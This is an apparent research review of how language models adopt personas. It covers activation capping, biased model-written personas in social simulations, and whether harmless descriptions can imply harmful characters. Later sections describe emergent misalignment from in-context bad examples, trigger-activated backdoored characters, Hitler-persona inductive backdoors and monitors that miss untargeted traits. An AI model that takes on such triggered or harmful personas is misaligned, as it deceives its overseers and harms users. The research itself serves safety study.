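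Models also move along the axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, particularly when users disclosed painful feelings or pressed the model to say what its existence was like. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, so a change of subject can bring a model back. In one case, a prompt gave Qwen the persona of a broker of inside information, and it consistently answered unethical requests. After a run of ordinary requests for explanations, it refused half the time to help obtain a fake passport.

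Coding may do less to keep a model's persona stable in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from ten organisations, working as coding agents over many steps. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. They drifted mainly in their tone and in how they described themselves.

Distance from the Assistant is a moderate warning sign of harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, let it answer a harmless question and then made a harmful request. The further Qwen was from the Assistant during the first answer, the more often it tended to give a harmful answer to the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Unlike the comparison with requested levels, this is a prediction of later behaviour. However, the axis does not separate good characters from bad ones. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave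 more harmful answers.

To keep models near their default persona, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a floor under the position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here h is the current list of activations, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 5. If the position h · v is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds three units of v, raising the position to 5.

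The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, roughly where the average default answer lies, and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, but prompts of this kind had worked 65% to 89% of the time without the floor, so more than a quarter would still succeed. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the settings by their results on all these tests, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

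Capping is also awkward for anyone who wants a persona, because it pulls every character towards the default one. The capped Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the requests or suggested legal alternatives. None of the four ability tests measured how well a capped model plays a harmless character.

### How much of the Assistant remains

A model that plays a character seems to keep much of its default persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B as itself, as four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as the author of short stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a dictionary of about 65,000. They amplified or suppressed individual features to see what each did.

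One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the default persona and all four characters, including the dog. Features for the Assistant's habits and identity were almost absent when the model wrote about characters in a story. The assigned personas added their own manner and subject matter to the Assistant, mostly in later layers.

This could help explain why characters slide back towards a generic helpful voice in long conversations, since that voice never went away. But each persona in the study was a single line beginning "You are", and a full psychological profile might displace more of the Assistant.

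Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate speaking as a character from describing one. The clearest was active in every story, in nearly all samples for three of the personas, and in 45% of samples for the teacher, the persona most like the Assistant. It was active in only 4% of ordinary Assistant samples, but in 23% when the user expressed stress and 16% when the user expressed anger. In those cases the model sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions, though nobody had asked it to play a character. This fits what Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations.

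### Directions that form early in training

If the persona selection model is right, a base model should already have directions for many characters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description.

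Researchers looked for vectors for four traits, namely evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. The humour vector appeared much later and was still weak at the end of pre-training, perhaps because joking takes more skill with language than being malicious. Early vectors also worked on the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Results on a second model, Apertus 8B, were broadly similar.

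Steering OLMo with vectors for evil or sycophancy became less effective after the post-training stage that trains it on preferences between replies, but the directions for these traits remained in the model. A chat model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it has no representation of a nastier character.

Lu and colleagues found similar results for the Assistant Axis. The main directions among roles were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma. When the researchers steered base models towards the Assistant and had them complete "My job is to", the completions more often described therapists, consultants and similar roles. Together these results support the persona selection model, but they do not show that post-training only selects a character, since it could also build new traits from existing directions.

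### Detecting a trait and changing it

A direction can be good for recognising a trait and poor for producing it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They put the explanations into new prompts, recorded the activations and fitted a linear probe for each trait:

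trait score = w · a + b.

The list w gives a weight to each activation, b is a constant, and w is also the direction for the trait. These directions cleanly separated adjectives that go with high levels of a trait from those that go with low levels, although the probes had not been trained on the adjectives. The probes were trained on scores the model itself had given the characters.

Steering was much less reliable. When the model had to pick five statements out of ten to describe itself, steering it along the extraversion direction could move it from introverted choices to extraverted ones. Steering hardly changed its open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer. When the prompt included a description of an extravert, steering stopped working even on the statements.

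The last result suggests that a persona prompt can overpower this kind of intervention, but the intervention was mild. Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Lu and colleagues steered at every token. Frising and Balcells also judged the open-ended answers by reading them, without a score that could detect small differences.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, had more success with sparse features. By comparing opposite reactions to the same situation, they found one feature for each Big Five trait in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, then turned each feature up or down. The model's advice on a separate set of everyday situations shifted in both directions and stayed coherent. The model explained its reasoning in its own words but had to choose one of the listed options, so this test falls between the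 two tasks that Frising and Balcells used.

### What a monitor would miss

With access to the weights, the software team could score its reviewer's profile for hostility before using it, compare the scores of two drafts of similar length, and watch for drift during a review. But the team would first have to think of checking for hostility, because a score for one trait can miss other differences between prompts. In the network with two numbers per token, a second prompt with activations of (8, 5) also scores 0.8 for bluntness, since (8 × 3 − 5 × 4) ÷ 5 = 0.8. It differs from the first prompt by (4, 3), which is a larger change than many that would affect the score, but this change is at right angles to the bluntness vector and so leaves the score the same. The difference could be a belief that people who hide errors deserve public embarrassment.

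Longer lists of traits help. The original list had three, while Zeng and colleagues' has 53 and Geng and colleagues' has 385. Some traits still can't be captured because the model won't act them out. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples, so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average. They also warn that a vector that successfully steers a trait may not be the only or complete representation of it.

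A persona can change how measurements of a model's internal state should be interpreted. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and others on an internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default persona, the direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it responds strongly to phishing. Lampinen and others found that a direction for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. A monitor built on that direction could therefore report what the character believes.

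A team whose reviewer runs on Claude or GPT cannot use any of these tools, because the models' developers do not give customers access to the activations. The team could score the profile on an open model instead, but the result might not hold for Claude or GPT. Of the 19 general traits that Zeng and colleagues tried, steering could amplify 16 in Qwen3-8B and only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. For a closed model, the team has to rely on tests of what the model writes.

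## What does a model add when it writes the persona itself?

A team has to know what to look for when it tests or monitors a persona, which is harder if a model wrote the description. Someone who asks for "a patient maths tutor" has said nothing about the tutor's age, politics or family. A model that has to describe a whole person fills in these details anyway, mostly with whatever is likely given the words so far, as it does when it continues any other text.

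Few people are typical in every respect, even if each typical detail is likely on its own. Suppose that five characteristics are independent among the people who fit a short description, and that 70% of these people have each one. Only 17% have all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), yet a writer model that always picks the likelier option gives all five to every persona. The model could avoid this by choosing each option as often as it occurs among people, but it would need accurate probabilities and would have to follow them. Persona collapse shows that performing models often vary too little, and writer models can fail in the same way.

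The wording of the request can reduce variety further. In an example from *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), the prompt tells a model to turn an existing persona into a German with "typical views" on family life, work and welfare. The new character must also be internally consistent, and detailed enough to answer every question in the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire. Real people often hold views that don't fit together, so requiring consistency probably removes still more variety.

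### People made from 24 answers

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) tested what models add when given only a person's questionnaire answers. They started with 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o had simulated the answers for an earlier study, based on a group of Spanish university students who were about 19 years old on average and 79% female. Five models then turned each set of answers into a biography. The models also had to fill in a form giving the person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and home, although none of the questions asks about these directly.

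The questionnaire measures three traits proposed by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, along with a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Two of these traits, extraversion and neuroticism, are also in the Big Five. The third is psychoticism. Psychologists associate high scores on it with aggression, antisocial behaviour and creativity, but a high score is not a diagnosis of any illness.

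Six of the 24 questions measure Psychoticism. To get the maximum score, a respondent has to:

- not worry about being in debt
- not worry about mistakes in their work
- be willing to take drugs with strange or dangerous effects
- prefer going their own way to acting by the rules
- deny that following society's rules is better than going their own way
- think that marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with

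Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to these six questions to give all 826 respondents the maximum score, and left the other 18 answers unchanged. The models then wrote a new set of personas. The table gives percentages of personas.

| Writer model | Women, original answers | Non-binary, original | Non-binary, Psychoticism raised | Progressive, original | Progressive, Psychoticism raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
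| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 29.2 | 88.8 | 34.6 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 16.5 | 38.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 3.2 | 96.7 | 8.7 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.4 | 98.7 |

Even before the change, the models produced very different populations from the same answers. GPT-3.5 wrote mostly women, and Llama 3.2 3B wrote only men. Each model did the task ten times with the original answers and its percentages hardly changed, so chance can't explain the difference. Across the models, most personas were white, in their late twenties or early thirties, and in highly educated jobs in big American cities, and none were Muslim or Jewish.

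Raising Psychoticism changed the politics of every model's personas, but drastically changed their gender in only two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's personas changed the most. Nearly all of its original personas were heterosexual, compared with fewer than 1% of the new ones. The share of white personas fell from 62% to 6%, and 82% of the new ones were in a category for other or unclear descriptions of race. The gender mix of GPT-3.5's personas stayed steady, but the share of centrists dropped from 75% to 18%.

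One respondent's two biographies show how little it took. From the original answers, GPT-4o wrote about Alex Morgan, a heterosexual woman of 34 with centrist politics who works as a freelance writer in Boston. This respondent already had two of the six points, so only four answers had to change. GPT-4o then wrote about Alex Carter, a non-binary artist of 29 with progressive politics, living in Portland, Oregon. (Qwen also called itself Alex Carter when Lu and colleagues steered it away from its default persona, a small sign of how narrow the range of likely names can be.)

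### Correlation and stereotype

Some of these additions have a basis in research. Amidei and colleagues cite studies of people in which higher Psychoticism went with liberal views, weaker religious belief and creativity. It is also reasonable to guess that someone who wants to do away with marriage is not a conservative. But a correlation among people usually leaves plenty of exceptions, and the writer model left very few, since 97.7% of personas are progressive.

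The change in gender has no such support. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high Psychoticism with being non-binary or LGBTQ+. The association with non-binary people came from GPT-4o and Claude rather than from the questionnaire, since Llama 3.1 70B wrote personas with similar scores and 94% of them were men. When the finished personas took the questionnaire again, GPT-4o's averaged 4.75 out of 6 for Psychoticism and Llama's averaged 4.50.

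Amidei and colleagues worry that such associations could present minorities as disordered, because psychologists connect Psychoticism with aggression. That concern is reasonable, but the six questions don't mention aggression, and the instructions to the writer models didn't mention Psychoticism. Alex Carter is honest, calm and principled. GPT-4o may have treated rejecting marriage and rules as a sign of being non-binary. That stereotype would still ruin a simulated population, but it is weaker evidence that the model associates non-binary people with cruelty.

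None of this is evidence about real non-binary or LGBTQ+ people, because the study had no human participants. GPT-4o simulated the answers, the researchers altered them, and language models wrote the biographies. Even in a survey of real people, knowing what share of high scorers belong to a group would not be enough to work out what share of the group scores high.

The Psychoticism scale is also not very reliable. Researchers use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions on a scale measure the same thing, and they usually look for at least 0.7. For Psychoticism, alpha was 0.57 in the original answers and ranged from 0.18 to 0.68 in the raised populations. The scale has similar problems when people answer it. The experiment is therefore easier to interpret as a test of six particular answers than as a test of a single trait.

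Raising neuroticism instead had smaller effects. The share of progressive personas rose to 48.1% and of non-binary ones to 39.7% with GPT-4o, while the share of women rose from 87.8% to 98.3% with Claude. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A builder who tested only for the requested personality would have found little wrong, because the personas' scores on traits the researchers had not changed mostly stayed close to the originals.

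Writer models also add beliefs and family history. Given the same respondent's original answers, Claude wrote a biography of Sarah Thompson, an accountant in Minneapolis with Irish-American roots. The respondent had disagreed that marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with. Claude gave Sarah a high regard for traditional values and generally conservative views on family life, which it attributed to her upbringing. Her values and views are a plausible reading of the answer, but the upbringing is invented, like the code reviewer's fishing town.

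### Simulated elections

A builder who needs one character can read its biography and remove whatever doesn't belong. That is harder to do with the thousands of biographies a researcher may use to simulate a country, where a slight bias in each can change the overall result.

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues (2025) used US presidential election forecasts and general opinion surveys to compare personas with different amounts of model-written detail. The more detail a model had written, the more skewed the simulated opinions became. The election forecasts moved towards the Democrats and away from the real results.

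This could happen even if the writer model has no political aim and never mentions a party. Suppose the census data describe a 61-year-old farmer in Nebraska, and the writer model adds that she volunteers at the library and worries about what the weather is doing to her land. Many Republican voters fit that description, but if such details appear more often in writing about Democrats, they will make the performing model more likely to have her vote for the Democrat.

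A long biography could also weaken the influence of the farmer's age and state, much as single traits lost most of their effect inside Zhou and colleagues' full profiles. The performing model would then revert to its default opinions. Length alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because Park and colleagues' long interview transcripts improved predictions.

Li and colleagues released about a million generated personas for others to study, and called for a systematic science of persona generation.

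### Does more detail help?

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. According to its subtitle, a more detailed and realistic profile "Is All You Need". All of its experiments used one model, DeepSeek V3.

The first experiment compared five model-written profiles with one-sentence versions of them, such as "You are a 23-year-old woman." The model answered a 120-item Big Five questionnaire about 300 times with each version. The full profiles gave more consistent scores for all five characters and made similar characters easier to tell apart. When a program tried to sort the mixed results of two young female characters by character, it scored 0.08 with the short versions and 0.92 with the full profiles, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

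This shows that detail makes a persona more consistent, which is useful if it has to behave the same way every day. But consistent scores aren't evidence that the detail is accurate, since an invented childhood could make them just as consistent as a real one.

In the second experiment, Bai, Huang and colleagues built populations of 600 personas and compared their Big Five scores at different ages with those of real people. For the first population, the model expanded census data into profiles. The second used the same profiles, but the questionnaire prompt told the model not to appear perfect or overly positive. For the third, the model wrote each profile as a novelist would, in at least 2,000 words, with memories, goals and fears. The fourth consisted of literary characters created by human authors.

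The table gives the distance from human scores, so lower is better. The last column combines the distances for all five traits:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²).

| Population | Neuroticism | Extraversion | All five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded census data | 32.23 | 21.05 | 70.25 |
| Same, with instruction not to idealise | 26.50 | 24.39 | 63.45 |
| Novelist's profiles | 9.98 | 30.80 | 51.21 |
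| Literary characters | 4.85 | 13.77 | 23.75 |

The expanded census profiles produced simulated people who were too agreeable, too conscientious and too calm. Telling the model to be honest in the questionnaire helped only a little, but the novelist's profiles helped much more, perhaps because a story needs people with problems. The researchers write that these profiles improved the age trend in extraversion, but the distance from human scores on that trait grew by almost half.

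The term "scaling law" overstates what four results can show when the method changed each time. The novelist's profiles differed from the standard ones in style as well as length. The literary characters also differed in authorship and source, and the model had probably read about many of them in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of detail from these other changes.

In an appendix, Bai, Huang and colleagues argue that rich detail about real people limits how much a model's own tendencies, such as its usual low neuroticism, affect its answers. With a synthetic profile, those tendencies affect the result twice, first when the model writes the profile and again when it answers as the character. They call this a "double bias" and recommend using real data or tightly constraining what the model can invent.

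The two papers agree that the source of the detail is crucial, but they appear to conflict over model-written detail, because the novelist's profiles were also synthetic and brought the population closer to real people. However, Bai, Huang and colleagues compared only different kinds of full profile in their population experiment and never tested the bare census data. If the bare data had given a distance of 40, then the standard profiles would have made the simulation worse and the novelist's style would have repaired part of the damage, which would fit Li and colleagues' results. A distance of 90 would make the two papers much harder to reconcile.

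They also measured different things. A profile could give a person a realistic level of anxiety and still get their vote wrong.

DeepPersona's profiles are also mostly model-written, yet they brought simulated survey answers closer to real ones, so the amount of model-written text probably doesn't determine the error by itself. The improvement may come from DeepPersona's attribute tree, which stops the writer model from returning to the same few subjects. On present evidence, letting a model invent personas freely is risky for simulating public opinion, and adding constraints or realistic flaws can reduce the error. Neither paper shows that a longer biography is better than a short, accurate description.

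### Personas from survey answers

*Position: Synthetic Persona Needs Explicit Grounding and Standardized Reporting* warns that people can mistake a vivid description for a realistic one. It asks anyone who uses synthetic personas to state where the information came from, whom it represents and what conclusions it can support. The easiest way to meet the first demand is to use real people's answers.

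In *German General Social Survey Personas*, Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues (2025) made 5,246 personas in this way, one for each participant in a representative survey of Germany. Each persona starts with basic facts such as sex, age and region. A program then adds survey answers, starting with those that best predict the rest of the survey, so no writer model selects which details about a person to include. The data already existed, whereas Park and colleagues' interviews cost up to $100 per participant.

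Language models given these personas predicted the spread of answers to other questions better than standard statistical classifiers did, particularly when the classifiers had few training examples.

Real survey data have gaps because not every participant gets every question. When Rupprecht and colleagues allowed up to 16 additional answers per persona, the average persona had 10.5 and none had all 16. They left the gaps empty, whereas a writer model would have filled them with likely answers.

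They used a model to turn the lists of answers into prose. Two of them checked 80 of these texts and found 69 accurate. In the rest, the model had left something out or got something wrong, for example by misreading a double negative. So a model can change facts even when it only has to rephrase them. Predictions were similar whether the answers were given as prose or as a list, which is a good reason to use the plain list.

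The choice of facts also matters. In a follow-up, *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) used four surveys from Germany and the United States and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. To predict answers to each target question, they built personas from five other survey answers and compared several ways of choosing the five. In one, a program chose the answers most strongly correlated with the target question. In others, a language model chose the answers it rated most important.

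Simple correlation worked best. The language models chose worse, and often chose differently when asked again. Even the largest Llama, which was the most consistent, made its most frequent choice for a question in only 58% of runs on average. This is a reason to be cautious about letting a writer model decide which details define a character, though the experiment tested predictions of survey answers, not fiction writing.

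Personas helped most on questions that divided people. Without a persona, the models did better on questions where most people agreed, probably because the models' default answers tend to match the majority view. An extra fact about the respondent can explain a disagreement, but it may only distract the model where nearly everyone agrees. Fröhling and colleagues always used five answers and did not test five random ones, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from choosing the answers carefully.

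Basing a persona on survey data does not guarantee an improvement. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports scores for two small models with and without personas. The models did much better than random guessing, but the personas made little difference. For respondents in their twenties, one of Llama 2 13B's scores was 0.365 without a persona and 0.370 with one, compared with 0.273 for random guessing. For respondents in their fifties, the persona lowered the same score from 0.374 to 0.360.

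*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gave each country four personas, one for each of three age groups and one for the whole population. It filled a fixed ten-slot template with average answers from the World Values Survey. This prevents a model from inventing opinions, but four averages can't represent the disagreements among people of the same age. If half of a country's young people are devout and half are atheists, the average young person is mildly religious and resembles almost none of them.

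Survey personas also go out of date and can lack detail. Rupprecht and colleagues' personas describe Germany in 2023, and the public data give only rough information on age, origin, occupation and income, to protect privacy. Surveys are also of little use to someone who wants an invented character. The code reviewer's builders could copy the practice of leaving unknown fields blank, but the performing model may then fill them in itself. When Bai, Huang and colleagues reduced one profile to a 33-year-old Black woman in a service job, DeepSeek inferred that she was empathetic, reliable and resilient, and its answers showed a consistent level of conscientiousness that nobody had specified.

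## Can a harmless description imply a harmful character?

A short description leaves out most of a character, and the model playing it fills in the rest, as DeepSeek did when it made a 33-year-old service worker reliable and resilient. A model could also add unpleasant traits, so a persona whose description is harmless in every line might still lie, bully or give dangerous advice. Because the trait would not be in the description, the builder could not delete it as they could the code reviewer's belief in public embarrassment.

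### The argument and what would refute it

The case for this risk has three steps:

1. In human writing, traits go together. Characters who are blunt, for example, are also cold more often than other characters are.
2. A model that learns to predict human writing learns which traits go together.
3. A description that names some traits therefore changes how likely the model is to show others.

This makes side effects likely, but not harmful ones. Side effects are harmful only if the requested traits are more common among harmful characters than among decent ones, by enough to outweigh everything else in the prompt and the model's training.

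The odds show how much that requires. If the details are independent,

odds(harmful | details) = odds(harmful) × r₁ × r₂ × …,

where each r is how many times more common a detail is among harmful characters than among others. Suppose that one character in 100 is harmful, so the odds are 1 to 99. Five details that are each 1.2 times as common among harmful characters raise the probability from 1% to about 2.5%. Five that are three times as common raise it to 71%, although any one of them alone would raise it only to 3%. Real details overlap, so the true increase would be smaller, and a single detail that points the other way, such as "patient with beginners", could undo much of it.

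A direct test would use pairs of descriptions that differ in one harmless trait, and measure harmful behaviour that neither description mentions. If the two descriptions in each pair led to the same behaviour, across many traits and models, the argument would fail in practice, whatever the models had learned about personality. It would also fail if trivial changes of wording had as large an effect as changing the trait.

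### Do models fill in traits that nobody mentioned?

The first two steps are fairly well supported, because the relations between traits that Geng and colleagues found inside a model closely match those in people's ratings of fictional characters. The correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.71 when the researchers removed comparisons between traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, which suggests that near-synonyms don't account for much of the match.

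Geng and colleagues also had the model read quoted lines from 256 characters and compared its activations with human ratings of the characters. The two agreed at least slightly for about 95% of the characters. Little John was an exception. The model represented him as cold and self-interested based on his blunt lines, though people had rated him a warm companion. A blunt code reviewer could similarly seem colder than the team intended. But the researchers did not test whether the model uses these relations when it plays a character.

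Evidence from questionnaires supports the third step. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models from seven companies the Big Five answers of 816 Chinese participants, with 20 answers from each. The models then played each participant and answered nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. The correlations between scales followed the human pattern closely, but every model exaggerated them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 1.42, so a correlation of 0.30 in people would be about 0.43 in the model's answers.

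This is not necessarily stereotyping. People answer questionnaires a little carelessly, and that weakens the correlations between them:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If both scales had a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would be 0.7 times the true one, and removing the carelessness would multiply it by 1.43, almost exactly Gemini's slope. Liu, Lu and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Whatever the cause, the simulated people are more consistent than real ones. In their written reasoning, the models first condensed the 20 answers into a short personality sketch, in effect a persona they wrote for themselves, and then answered from it, which could explain the greater consistency.

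Much less information can be enough, as Bai, Huang and colleagues showed with their service worker. Post-training does not reliably weaken this tendency. In the small models Zhou and colleagues tested, the average effect of a one-sentence persona after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model.

None of these studies measured harm. Harmless text did lead Linnea the librarian to refuse and the extraverted personas to repeat popular myths. These results are slightly closer to evidence of harm, but neither amounts to a harmful character.

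Fiction contains harmful characters that a model can draw on. Marks and colleagues began a private thought for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous machines, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged such a goal. The mention of a secret goal already suggested a villain, but the model supplied the specific goal. A persona prompt that describes a mysterious AI with hidden depths might have a similar effect.

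### When the prompt contains bad examples

Stronger evidence of harm comes from prompts that contain examples of bad behaviour. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow bad examples. Researchers first found it by training models on such examples, including the insecure code described earlier. Afonin and colleagues then showed in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) that examples in the prompt can produce it without changing the weights. They explain it as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it worse.

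Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined which part of the prompt is responsible. They placed eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports before 64 other questions. In one version, the answers appeared as earlier replies in a dialogue the model had to continue. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents. A second model judged whether each new answer was coherent and misaligned.

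With the dialogue format, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the investment examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. With the documents, both rates were below 1%. Some of the 64 questions were about money or danger, but on 35 questions unrelated to such subjects, the dialogue rates were still 28.6% and 31.4%. For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. People who checked 320 of the answers without knowing which format had produced them found similar rates.

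Other models reacted very differently to the investment examples.

| Model | Misaligned after dialogue | Misaligned after documents | Answers per format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 0.0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |

The zeros are encouraging but are based on few answers. A model that misbehaved 9% of the time would still show no misbehavior in a set of 32 answers about once in 20 attempts.

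The difference between the formats matters for persona prompts, because a persona prompt also gives the model text to follow. When the researchers told Gemini to continue the style and attitude of the harmful documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with safe documents produced none. A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence also reduced the rate to zero, even when the user's message told the model to follow the text. That protection is of little use for a persona, which the model is supposed to follow.

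Liu, Wang and colleagues also replaced the examples with descriptions of a character. Openly misaligned descriptions affected answers on other subjects, producing misaligned answers to between 33% and 69% of the questions, while safe descriptions produced none in 384 answers. Of their experiments, this is the closest to an ordinary persona prompt, and the result favours the sceptic. But the safe descriptions were a control, and a typical persona, which might have quirks and an unhappy childhood, is neither openly bad nor designed to be safe.

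### What training experiments add

The next results come from fine-tuning, so they show what a model can learn to associate and not what a prompt will do.

Marks and colleagues report that a 2025 study of GPT-4o by Miles Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that became more active in models with emergent misalignment. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature increased the misbehaviour, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned. Since system prompts and training can both move a model along the same persona vectors, a prompt could in principle bring out such a character too.

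*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025), the source of the archaic bird names, reports the result closest to this question. The researchers trained a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify Hitler by itself, but the trained model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

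This is how the odds would change if many weak clues pointed to the same character. If each fact doubled the odds of a character that started at one in a million, 20 facts would make that character about as likely as not. Harmless details did imply a harmful character here, but the researchers chose them to fit one notorious man, whose biography appears throughout the training data. A writer model that invents a code reviewer isn't fitting its details to a particular person, and most of them will suggest different characters.

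In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator in the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator instead, although the training data contained no examples of that behaviour. The date, a harmless detail in itself, determined which version of the character appeared.

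Training can also leave a bad character dormant. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. GPT-5 had written the answers in the character of an evil, sycophantic or fabricating assistant. When the researchers placed harmful requests in prompts that suited the trained character, the models gave usable harmful answers 45% to 81% of the time, compared with 0% to 1% before training.

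In a second version, the training data showed the bad character only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have shown few problems. When the trigger was present and the prompt suited the character, they gave usable answers to 44% to 95% of harmful requests. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model and adds a persona could activate a harmful disposition that neither the persona nor the usual tests reveal.

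Su and colleagues treat character as a hidden variable that training sets and prompts activate. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to a generally evil persona. They trained models on four sets of bad examples and scored the models' answers to 822 prompts for harmfulness. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training examples in the original model's activations (average rank correlation −0.73). Misalignment also fell by 52.5% on average when the researchers recast advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content.

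They also compared trained models with models that had only read an evil system prompt. The prompted models were more harmful, with an average score of 50 out of 100, compared with 28 for the trained models. On average, the prompted models' harmfulness hardly depended on distance from the training examples, but the correlation between the two ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. These results are a good reason not to assume that rates measured after training apply to persona prompts. They also raise a concern about the prompts themselves, since a harmful character established by a prompt may not stay close to any particular subject.

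Other work suggests caution about the size of these effects. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models quickly returned to good behaviour, but this depended largely on the length of the training answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the usual misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores. Models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in quite different ways. However, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a consistent pattern, in which the better a model learns a trait in one domain, the more it shows the trait in another, and this relation is about the same across model families and sizes.

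### The pull of the default persona

A chat model leans strongly towards its default persona, so a harmful character is very unlikely before the model reads any description.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a system prompt that explicitly told it to accept harmful requests, and it accepted 76% of them. If a small model refuses about a quarter of such requests even under direct orders, a faint hint in a biography should have far less effect. Su and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Their untrained models gave harmful answers at most 1% of the time to prompts that suited a bad character but didn't openly ask for a violation. The two studies used different models and requests, so the gap between 76% and 1% is only a rough guide to the difference between an order and a hint.

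A decent persona also gives limited protection when the underlying model is harmful. After Zhao and colleagues trained the same model to accept harmful requests, it still accepted 26% of them when a system prompt told it to refuse.

They argue that the default persona influences all the others, so the effects of training that changes it spread widely. In 120 trained models, a habit learned under one system prompt tended to stay with that prompt if the prompt's character was far from the default (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). They cite a case at OpenAI, where training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a nerdy persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they did not belong. Someone who later wrote a persona for that model could not have detected this habit by reading their own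 description.

### The missing experiment

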